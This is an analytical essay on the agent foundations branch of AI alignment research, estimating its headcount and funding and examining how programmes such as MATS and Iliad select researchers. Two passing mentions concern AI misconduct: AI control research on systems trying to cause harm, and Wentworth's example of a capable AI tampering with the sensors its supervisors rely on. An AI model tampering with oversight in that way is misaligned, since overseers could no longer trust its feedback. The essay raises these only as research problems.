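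Neither the companies nor the universities have adopted MIRI's programme as a whole, and they have neglected self-trust most. They have taken more interest in broad questions about agency. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, has a section called "What is an agent?" and calls for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure in an AI system. A young mathematician who accepts that invitation could plausibly build a career on causal models or the theory of learning, but would still have to apply to Resolution or look for a grant to work on tiling.

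## Is the field short of money or of people?

Ryan Kidd's *Why I funded PIBBSS* gives evidence for three different answers. Kidd wrote that the large AI safety funders had been moving away from agent foundations, which suggests that able theorists go unpaid. He also wrote that people who can link theory to experiments are hard to find and take years to develop, which suggests that funders have too few people they can trust with a grant. The few who succeed usually build organisations, teams or grant programmes around themselves, so without them the field would lack mentors and organisers.

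If the field is short of money, a donor with $1 million could employ five or more theorists at once. If it is short of trusted people, the same money would go to weaker projects. If it is short of mentors, the donor would do better to pay senior researchers to teach.

### How many researchers there are

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is the most complete recent count. It estimates that technical AI safety has 604 full-time equivalents in 67 active organisations, about twice the author's estimate for 2022. The author guessed intuitively after looking at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and research output.

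The count lists eight people under the label "agent foundations", all in groups outside MIRI's original programme. The table regroups the count's entries by the three definitions of the field.

| Definition | Full-time equivalents, 2025 | Groups included |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations, narrow sense | 0 | None since MIRI closed its team |
| Agent foundations, broad sense | 21 | CORAL (2), Dovetail (5), Orthogonal (1), ACS (5), Conitzer's group (8) |
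| Mathematical alignment | 35 | The above, with the Alignment Research Center (4), Timaeus (8) and Simplex (2) |
| All technical AI safety | 604 | 67 organisations |

The count of zero is wrong, because Demski, Eisenstat and Payor were all working on grants in 2025. The count was mainly by organisation, so researchers who lose their employer usually drop out of the total. Counting by name gives about seven people in 2026: the five at Resolution, Payor, and Wyeth at Waterloo. The broad figure is also too low, because the theorists at Google DeepMind are not counted separately from the 30 people listed for the whole company.

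The total for the whole field may also be too low. A reader noticed that the author's figures for past years had risen with each revision, and suggested that the true present figure might be 50 to 100 per cent higher, which would mean 900 to 1,200 people. The author replied that part of the change came from a simpler model, which assumes that every organisation has always had its present size. Because of this assumption, the data cannot show how fast agent foundations grew or shrank.

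*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) estimates how many people work on each line of research. Its compilers used only public information and spent about an hour on each entry. Nine entries cover the theory of agency in the broad sense, including Kosoy's agenda (3 people), Dovetail (2), causal models (1 to 10) and natural abstractions (1 to 10). Together they total between 12 and 66 people, a range too wide to show whether the field is growing.

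*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is no more precise. It names eight people under agent foundations but gives no estimate of the total. It estimates that 1 to 10 people work on tiling but names only Demski, who is also one of the eight, so adding the two groups would count him twice. According to *Methodology*, the compilers mostly found research that was far enough along to write up as a paper, so they were most likely to miss theorists in the early years of a project.

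Agent foundations is tiny by all these counts. Even 66 people would be about a tenth of the 2025 total for technical safety, and the field defined narrowly is nearer to 1 per cent.

The number of people needed is harder to estimate. When a reader called the 2025 total puny, its author replied that the Apollo programme needed about 400,000 people and the law of gravitation needed one. He or she thought a few thousand might be enough for AI safety, as they were for the Human Genome Project. But the genome's length and the method for reading it were known, while agent foundations researchers are still looking for the right concepts, so more people would help mainly by raising the chance that one of them finds something new.

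### How much money there is

Estimates of spending on the whole field are old or partial. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites about $9 million for 2017, $40 million for the effective altruism movement's spending in 2019, and $10 million to $50 million for 2020. These figures come from different authors who counted different things, so they do not form a trend.

The publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024 in the 2024 review adds up to at least $70 million, not counting the $4 billion that companies invested in Anthropic. The true total must be higher, because the review gives no figure for many entries. Kosoy's agenda, Dovetail and Orthogonal's main proposal together received $238,000 of the $70 million, about 0.3 per cent. But the review gives only $55,000 for Orthogonal's proposal, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list shows $713,000 due to Orthogonal in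 2023 alone. Using the larger figure raises the share to a little over 1 per cent. The 2025 review stopped collecting funding figures.

Transformer, a publication about AI that Open Philanthropy also funds, estimated that Open Philanthropy spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The table lists this figure alongside other sums, which cannot be added together because they cover different periods and purposes.

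| Source of money | Sum | Period | Known to have gone to agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, technical alignment and oversight | About $12 million | 2024 | Unclear |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, all causes | $19.9 million | 2024 | $0.10 million narrow, $0.16 million broad |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, all causes | $34.9 million | 2025 | $1.05 million narrow, $2.38 million broad |
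| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59 million | 2024 to 2027 | Kosoy's project, now closed |
| UK Alignment Project | £27 million | Awarded in 2026 | None of the three grants described is narrow |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional | From 2026 | A team of five |

Another way to estimate yearly spending is to multiply headcount by pay. At $120,000 to $207,000 each, the 21 people in the broad field would cost $2.5 million to $4.3 million a year, and the seven in the narrow field would cost $0.8 million to $1.4 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 figures are close to the lower end of both ranges. At the same rates, all 604 people in technical safety would cost $72 million to $125 million, though AI companies pay much more per person.

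Theory also seems to receive less money per person. In the 2024 review, Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, has nine people and $6.4 million, or about $711,000 per person over the two years. Dovetail has $30,000 per person and Kosoy's agenda $41,000. Some of Redwood's money probably pays for computing or for later years, and the theorists may have had unannounced income. Those differences could explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it, because Redwood's figure is at least 17 times as large as the others.

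### Whether able researchers go unpaid

The best evidence that money was short comes from 2024. Demski was still without support two months after leaving MIRI, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's only narrow grant that year went to Eisenstat. Both men had funding in 2025 and joined Resolution in 2026, so their cases show a temporary gap of about a year. Researchers who left for other jobs have less reason to write about it publicly, so the record probably understates how many the field lost.

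MIRI had ample reserves and praised the team it closed, so a shortage of money or capable people does not explain the closure. But the rest of the field could not draw on those reserves, so they are weak evidence of how hard it was to get a grant elsewhere.

The team would have cost about $1 million a year, a twelfth of what Open Philanthropy spent on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. It is unclear whether the team applied there, but Open Philanthropy could have afforded to fund it. Agent foundations was short of money mainly because few donors thought it worth paying for. More money for AI safety in general would not help unless some of it reached donors who value theory.

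### Whether funders lack people they trust

For Resolution, at least, experienced people are harder to find than money. It plans to employ 40 to 80 people, so even the unconditional $108 million comes to at least $1.35 million per person, including computing. Coefficient Giving's quick decision on Resolution shows that a large funder can move fast when it trusts the applicants.

The grant is weaker evidence about agent foundations, because that is only one of Resolution's lines of work. A year earlier, AFFINE received little when it applied on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. The ability of MIRI's former staff cannot have changed much in that time, but the funder, the leadership and the plan were all different, and any of them could explain the different result.

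Many people are interested in alignment theory when someone offers money or a place to study it. The Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications, and ILIAD and AFFINE both had more applicants than places. The large number of applicants to these new programmes is often taken as a sign that there are plenty of people, but the applicants may not be good at alignment theory or want to work on agency, which was a small part of the Alignment Project's agenda.

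AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and first announced 60 grants, leaving about 40 others that its staff had thought worth developing. At the average grant of £450,000, funding those too would have cost about £18 million. AISI has not said whether its assessors wanted to fund most of them, which would mean money was the limit, or thought most had fallen short, which would mean good proposals were scarce.

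Even if trusted people really are scarce, earlier funding decisions might be the cause. Kidd wrote in 2024 that AI safety employers had little demand for people who connect theory with experiments. A young mathematician who saw that would reasonably train for something else. Technical AI safety as a whole has grown by about 21 per cent a year, according to the 2025 count, so it can attract people when there are jobs. Theorists would take longer to arrive, because they need a year or two of support after their first training. Funders who began paying for newcomers now might not know until 2028 or 2029 whether it had worked.

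### Whether mentors and organisers are the limit

Kidd's account of MATS shows one way mentors limit a field. MATS chose scholars to suit its mentors' preferences, not for their own research ideas, so the mentors largely determined which subjects newcomers could study. Demski's is the only agent foundations stream in the autumn 2026 theory track, so a good applicant with a different idea about agency has no obvious place to pursue it. AFFINE also found good mentors scarce, and it too relied partly on Demski.

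Existing researchers seem to have enough time to mentor many more people. In Demski's MATS stream, four fellows take up six hours of a mentor's week. If each of the seven people in the narrow field did the same, they could train 28 fellows at a time, more than the 21 people in the whole broad field on the 2025 count. But Altair struggled to follow the projects of his four fellows, and some good researchers may teach badly or not want to teach. The 28 fellows would also all need salaries afterwards, so relieving the shortage of mentors would soon make the shortage of money worse.

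The field is also short of organisers. One reader of the 2025 count argued that the whole safety field could spend its existing resources much faster. Agent foundations partly fits this description. MIRI's former team had no common employer for about two years, and the Resolution grant arrived soon after a new organisation existed to receive it. This is a single case, and the founders' reputations may have mattered more than the organisation's existence.

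People tend to report the shortage they see in their own work. Theorists write about grants, Resolution's founders about recruitment, and course organisers about mentors. They can all be right, because they deal with researchers at different stages. The evidence for a shortage of money is strongest for experienced researchers between 2024 and 2025, and Resolution has since eased the shortage for some of them. Newcomers seem to lack mentors first, and then money for the two years or so after a fellowship.

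### What AI systems that write proofs change

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written, many with proofs in Lean. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

Systems like this could let a small group of theorists do the work of a larger one, at least when the question is precise. Demski already finds that AI models help him with his research, but proofs are only part of that work. His theorem about agents that choose one action at a time depends on an assumption he calls unjustifiable. Even if a model could prove the theorem in an hour, someone would still have to decide whether the assumption could hold for a real system and what to try if it could not. These manuscripts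 are also general mathematics, and OpenAI chose which ones to publish, so they are weak evidence of how the model would do on a question that nobody has yet stated properly.

If AI systems produced many more proofs, the field would also need more expert readers. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but a person has to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. The editors of *Alignment* consider $3,000 a reasonable payment for reviewing a paper. At that rate, reviewing 722 manuscripts would cost about $2.2 million, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to narrow agent foundations in four years. AI systems may therefore reduce the need for people who can write proofs and increase the need for people who can choose questions and judge answers, who were already the hardest to find. They could also make it harder for newcomers to earn a funder's trust by proving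 a modest theorem.

### Data that would settle the question

Funders hold the most useful evidence. They could publish how many applications they rejected, grouped by the reason for rejection and by how skilled the assessors thought the applicant was. Money would be the limit if funders had turned down many strong theorists for lack of it, and people would be the limit if most rejected applicants had weak proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund could also publish the curves that show how much its recommenders value each additional dollar for a grantee. If the recommenders still placed a high value on another dollar for theorists when the budget ran out, more money would have helped.

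Counting rejected applications would miss people who never applied. Someone would need to trace former staff of MIRI and former fellows of PIBBSS, MATS and Dovetail, and ask those who left the subject why they left and what salary, for how long, would bring them back. A list of names, updated each year, would also keep independent researchers in the count. The field, narrowly defined, is small enough for one person to compile such a list in a few days.

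Programmes could report how many qualified applicants they turned away because no suitable mentor was free. This figure differs from the number of applicants per place, which also rises when a course is well advertised or pays generously.

Resolution's hiring will soon test whether the field is short of money or of people. Its agent foundations team has money and plans to recruit experienced researchers first. If it quickly fills those posts with people who had been living on short grants, capable theorists were available but underpaid. If the posts stay empty for a year despite good salaries, the field lacks experienced people. The team could also hire from Dovetail, CORAL or the universities, which would not increase the number of theorists.

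## Who gets to do the work

Whether the field has enough people depends partly on whom programmes and funders are willing to choose. Suppose 1,000 people could do good research on agency, but to enter the field each must move to London or Berkeley for some months, get a visa in time, live on savings between grants, understand the forums' vocabulary and find a referee whom funders trust. If each requirement excludes half of the people left, about 31 remain. They may be no better at research than the other 969, but they all have some money, the right contacts and the freedom to travel. Because of this selection effect, an observer can easily mistake those traits for signs of a good researcher.

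### What each route asks for

Iliad selects people for its autumn 2026 programmes on "estimated mathematical strength". In practice this usually means a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, though Iliad also considers research experience, general competence and motivation. The bar for its month-long course was fairly low in April 2026, when it took 16 of 40 applicants. Iliad told one person, who had taken calculus and probability courses and taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis, that they would probably have got in. It thought later rounds might be more competitive but said this was hard to predict.

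Iliad's research fellowship is more selective. It seeks people at the level of those who have or are working towards a doctorate, but does not require the degree. However, the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Iliad Fellowship*, a listing with an AI-generated description, gives a doctorate or postdoctoral post as a requirement. People with neither who believed this would not apply, so they would not appear in a count of rejected applicants. PIBBSS also aims its winter fellowship at doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, but encourages others with comparable experience to apply.

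At MATS, mentors review and rank their applicants. MATS then combines the mentors' rankings with the applicants' own to make offers. Depending on the mentor, applicants may also face MATS's coding tests, work tests and interviews. MATS says it wants people traditional routes might overlook, including technical researchers with no machine learning experience.

Applicants for individual grants have to convince a fund manager or recommender rather than pass an entrance test. Because so few people can assess the research, the opinion of someone the funder trusts probably counts for a great deal.

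| Route | Main basis for selection | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iliad Intensive, April 2026 | Mathematical ability | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Long-Term Future Fund, January 2022 to April 2023 | A fund manager's judgement | 327 grantees | 37.4% |
| UK Alignment Project, first round | Proposal and record of relevant work | 60 of more than 800 | About 7.5% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | Automated scoring, then mentors' rankings | About 120 of 2,200 | About 5.5% |
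| PIBBSS winter fellowship | Research experience at doctoral level | About 20 places | Unknown |

None of these rates is for agent foundations alone. Most MATS applicants probably wanted to run experiments or study policy, and the Long-Term Future Fund also funded work on many other subjects. A programme can also have a low rate just because it is famous and pays well.

### Evidence from MATS admissions

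The best evidence on whether such filters pick good researchers comes from MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of five cohorts on a website that is not MATS's own. It draws on anonymised applications and mentors' ratings, which suggests that an insider wrote it.

In the summer 2026 round, MATS used language models to remove weak applicants and score the others. MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* (2026), from the same unsigned source, gives the formula for people who wanted to do experimental research:

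score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Mathematics made up a fifth of the technical skills mark that MATS gave applicants, or 7 per cent of the total mark. MATS also multiplied the research mark by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was far from the subjects they had applied for.

Suppose each part is marked out of 10. A mathematician gets 9 for research in a distant subject, 10 for mathematics, 4 for software, 2 for machine learning and 6 for soft skills, for a total of 5.1. An engineer with the same soft skills gets 6 for directly relevant research, 4 for mathematics, and 8 each for software and machine learning, for a total of 6.4. The formula is sensible for choosing people to run experiments on language models, but it would tend to exclude theorists who want to learn to test their ideas, the "connectors" whom Kidd found so scarce. Applicants to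 the theory track did not go through this formula.

The coding test predicted who would get into MATS. In three cohorts, a randomly chosen successful applicant outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70 to 78 per cent of the time. Among fellows, however, test scores barely correlated with mentors' later ratings, so the analysis recommends giving the test much less weight. That is probably right for theorists, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because mentors rated only admitted applicants. Those with poor coding scores usually got in because of some other strength, so coding could seem irrelevant among fellows even if it would matter among all applicants.

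All the information in the application combined explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. The ratings are also a crude measure of success. Mentors marked fellows on four qualities, but the marks mostly rose and fell together, so they may reflect little more than a general impression. Average ratings barely changed as MATS made its selection more centralised, and the author concludes that the applicant pool limits quality more than the scoring does. Another possible explanation is that mentors give similar marks every year, whoever their fellows are.

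A reference from an AI safety organisation helped applicants more than any other kind, but it was only modestly related to their later ratings, and most of that relationship disappeared once the analysis accounted for other information. Contacts therefore seem to have been more useful for getting in than for predicting good work. The author still wants mentors to see which applicants have such references, because the information is easy to provide. But showing it to mentors would further advantage people the field's employers already know.

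### Place, visas, savings and contacts

Iliad's programmes take place in person in London or Berkeley. Iliad can provide a letter of invitation but not a visa. Applicants for the course that begins on 2 November had to apply by 28 September and should hear back within two weeks, which may leave them only three weeks to arrange travel and any visa.

MATS has more ways around visa problems. According to MATS, about half its fellows are international, and some can work remotely if their mentor agrees. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* lists London as a fallback for people who cannot get a US visa. Of roughly 120 people who received offers that summer, 108 accepted, so visas can't have stopped more than about a tenth of those chosen. These figures leave out people who never applied because they expected to be refused a visa. PIBBSS's winter programme in Cape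 Town provides accommodation, a return flight and visa letters, so it may suit some researchers who would struggle to reach London.

The programmes cover most living costs, but newcomers need savings for the months between a fellowship and a first grant. No one knows how many give up at that point. One theorist described working on the hardest version of the problem several times, for months at a stretch, isolated and without funding, and burning out each time. The theorist partly blamed funders and wondered whether living in Berkeley instead of Philadelphia would have helped. The account is believable, but a single case is not enough to separate the effects of isolation, lack of money and an extremely difficult problem.

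The evidence about contacts and vocabulary is a little better. A commenter presenting MATS's view listed the main sources of applicants in its latest round, at the end of 2024. Personal recommendations came first, followed by posts on X, introductory AI safety courses, LessWrong, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and student groups. Most of these reach people who already know someone in the field or follow its discussions. People who start with a course may not come across agent foundations either. Another commenter noted that BlueDot, which runs the best-known introductory course, had dropped its module on the subject.

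Applicants may also break unwritten rules. The MATS analysis found that reviewers were in effect penalising applications that detection software judged to be AI-written, although MATS had no explicit policy. This could hurt people who use AI to improve their English.

The small number of mentors limits choice even for those who get in. In summer 2026, 40 of the 108 people who accepted a place at MATS went to their first-choice mentor or group, and 66 went to one of their top three. An applicant who wants to run experiments can have several reasonable choices, but a theorist who wants to study agency has only Demski's group in the autumn programme, and any second choice would mean working on a different subject.

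### Surveys of the field

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers on their demographics, personality and views on the field, and reported the results in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. Their company, AE Studio, recruited people openly and anonymously, and donated to alignment organisations in return for responses. According to AE Studio's *Survey for alignment researchers!*, this and related surveys had raised about $10,000 by early March 2024.

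The method probably affected who answered. One critic saw the survey in AI Safety Camp's group chat when the camp's funding was in doubt, and filled it in largely to earn the camp a $40 donation, despite being unsure whether they counted as an alignment researcher. Another expected busy people to ignore a survey from a little-known company. The survey's defenders pointed to the range of organisations represented and the number of funded researchers who took part. Respondents generally did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but people who did expect it might have been too busy to answer.

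The survey provides very little information about agent foundations. The field, broadly defined, accounts for 21 of the 604 people in the 2025 count of technical AI safety, so a representative sample of 125 would include about four of them. That is too few to show whether theorists differ from other researchers in background or temperament. A survey of the theorists alone would need to reach almost all of them, which is possible because there are so few.

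### Wentworth's argument about easy problems

Filters can also act on people who are already in the field. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth compares most alignment researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He calls this "streetlighting". He takes it as given that most research is like this and tries to explain why.

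In his main example, two newcomers join a programme or get a short grant. Alice works on how to make an AI system reveal what it knows when its developers cannot check. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress and moves to governance. Bob works on debate and produces small but tangible results. He carries on, and funders keep supporting him because they can see his progress much more easily than they can judge whether it matters.

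This would change a field quickly. Suppose 100 people start on hard questions and 100 on easy ones, and each needs a visible result every year to get another grant. If 10 per cent succeed each year on hard questions and 60 per cent on easy ones, one person is left on the hard questions after two years and 36 on the easy ones. This happens even if no funder prefers easy questions. Wentworth accepts that the easy questions could still be the right ones. His model shows that a subject's popularity is poor evidence of its importance, which is a weaker claim than his title implies.

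Wentworth thinks newcomers also "flinch" from hard questions. His third character, Carol, notices that a capable AI might tamper with the sensors its supervisors rely on, and wonders how to manage without trustworthy feedback. She sees nowhere to start, so she returns to something easier and then finds a reason for it, such as a simplifying assumption. Wentworth says that if someone argues her out of one reason, she will find another. This is hard to test because every reason a researcher gives counts as an excuse, and a researcher with a good reason would look the same.

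His remedy is to recruit different people. He blames student clubs in the effective altruism movement for bringing in ordinary science undergraduates, and thinks hard problems need roughly the ability and knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist. He does not insist on a doctorate, since he has only an undergraduate degree. In the discussion he explained that physicists know many kinds of applied mathematics and can borrow a method that worked on a similar problem. He also wants recruits to form a community mostly separate from the present field, and cites the people at ILIAD as an example of researchers who could see a way forward.

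### Replies to Wentworth

His account of recruitment fits MATS, the largest programme, badly. The commenter who listed its sources of applicants said that only about 20 per cent of scholars in the last four programmes had been undergraduates, and that about half were working professionals. Student groups were the least important of the six main sources. These figures do not show how much mathematics or physics the scholars knew.

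Leo Gao, an AI researcher, objected that most work in any field is poor and that a few people do good work anyway. In the same exchange, a commenter pointed out that some of the most important papers on scaling up language models attracted little interest when they appeared. Wentworth agreed that most research in every field is poor, but complained that in alignment the poor work is also the most popular. He made an exception for interpretability, which he thought could plausibly solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time.

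Another critic argued that theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so most of them must be wrong. Someone who refuses to be distracted from their chosen problem may therefore spend years on an irrelevant question or a hopeless method. The critic thought this had done about as much harm as streetlighting, and cited research agendas from 2018 that had made little progress. This is a serious objection for agent foundations, because theorists can work for a long time without an experiment that would show their mistakes.

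Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, was flattered that Wentworth had praised the conference but uneasy that his essay had pulled it into an "alignment culture war". He considered theory neglected and possibly crucial, but thought that dismissing all other research was unfair and would make it harder to persuade people to support theory. Of two reviewers who later returned to the essay, one scored it −4 and called much of what Wentworth criticised a correct preference for tractable problems. The other scored it +4 for its account of streetlighting and recruitment, but thought that people with good taste could do excellent work by following their curiosity.

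Several people who replied to *The Field of AI Alignment* had felt these pressures. One junior researcher said they had taken longer to stop rushing out papers because short grants required visible progress. A researcher whom MIRI had once supported said that status also discouraged theoretical work, because after MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. These accounts support Wentworth's selection model, but they come from people who chose to reply to his essay, so they cannot show how common the experience is.

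A doctoral student in physics, close to the kind of recruit Wentworth wanted, knew only of MATS and feared doing "streetlight research" there. Someone suggested PIBBSS. Another commenter warned that MATS would surround the student with people discussing fashionable topics, and preferred to pay students like this one about $30,000 a year to think for themselves. A supporter of MATS defended its mentoring but agreed that scholars should not have to write competitive grant applications so early, and wanted some of them to get one to two years of unconditional funding. Someone with a Cambridge doctorate in string theory invited offers of money. At least some physicists already want to do this work but lack a salary, so recruitment may not be the main obstacle.

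Others doubted that a physicist's training was the right criterion. One commenter emphasised originality, good judgement and a willingness to stay confused, and noted that Einstein took about ten years to get from his first idea to a result. A sceptic replied that everyone they had seen do promising work in this area was also visibly very clever. No programme's published criteria include a tolerance for long confusion, and a short interview would be a poor way to measure it.

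### The case for strict filters

Mentors have little time, and a weak fellow takes up as much of it as a strong one. In summer 2026, about 1,140 MATS applicants did not reach the stage at which mentors review applications. Reviewing each for half an hour would have taken mentors about 570 hours. Among applicants who did reach that stage, mentors rarely ranked those with the lowest automated scores. This agreement between the scores and the mentors' opinions does not show that the rejected applicants would have done badly.

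Strict selection matters more in theory than in experimental work. Weak experimenters often become apparent within months, when their experiments fail or nobody can repeat them. But a weak theorist can produce correct but useless theorems for years, and the few people able to notice may be busy with their own research. Even the theorist from Philadelphia, who felt let down by funders, thought that careless changes to funding would make things easy for grifters.

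Iliad's criterion is attractive because it is strict about ability without being strict about everything else. An interviewer can test mathematics in an hour, and the result depends less on whom the applicant knows than a reference does. But mathematical strength does not show whether someone can choose a good question, which is becoming the scarcer skill as AI systems get better at proofs. When someone asked whether a physics degree with some proof-based courses was enough, an organiser said yes and cheerfully added that "Claude can fill in the rest". If that is even partly true, programmes should give more weight to the questions applicants want to answer.

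### How to test the filters

MATS could test its selection with a lottery. It put about 63 people on a waiting list in summer 2026. In future rounds it could fill some places by drawing at random from the waiting list, then compare how many of those drawn and not drawn were still doing research two years later. It would need about 120 people in each group to reliably distinguish a success rate of 30 per cent from one of 15 per cent. With 30 people drawn and 30 not drawn in each round, this would take four rounds, which is less than two years at MATS's present pace, plus two years of follow-up. The study would cover all of AI safety, because agent foundations has too few applicants for a separate result.

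Testing the influence of references would be quicker. Two groups of assessors could rank the same applications, one with names and references and the other without. If the rankings differed widely, contacts would matter more than the written evidence. People who already advise the Long-Term Future Fund or the Survival and Flourishing Fund could do the ranking, so it would take a few days of their time.

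Wentworth's claim about physicists is also testable, and one commenter asked whether anyone had tried. An organiser could give physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists the same open problem and a month to work on it. Judges who did not know the participants' backgrounds would then assess the results. The judges should include people from outside the field, because specialists may favour work that resembles their own.

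The most useful test funders could run is to randomly give some newcomers six-month grants and others two-year grants, and record what each person worked on at the start and end. If the people on short grants moved to easier subjects much more often, Wentworth would be right about the effect of short funding. If both groups moved equally often, funders would have to look for another cause of these moves, such as the difficulty of the problems.
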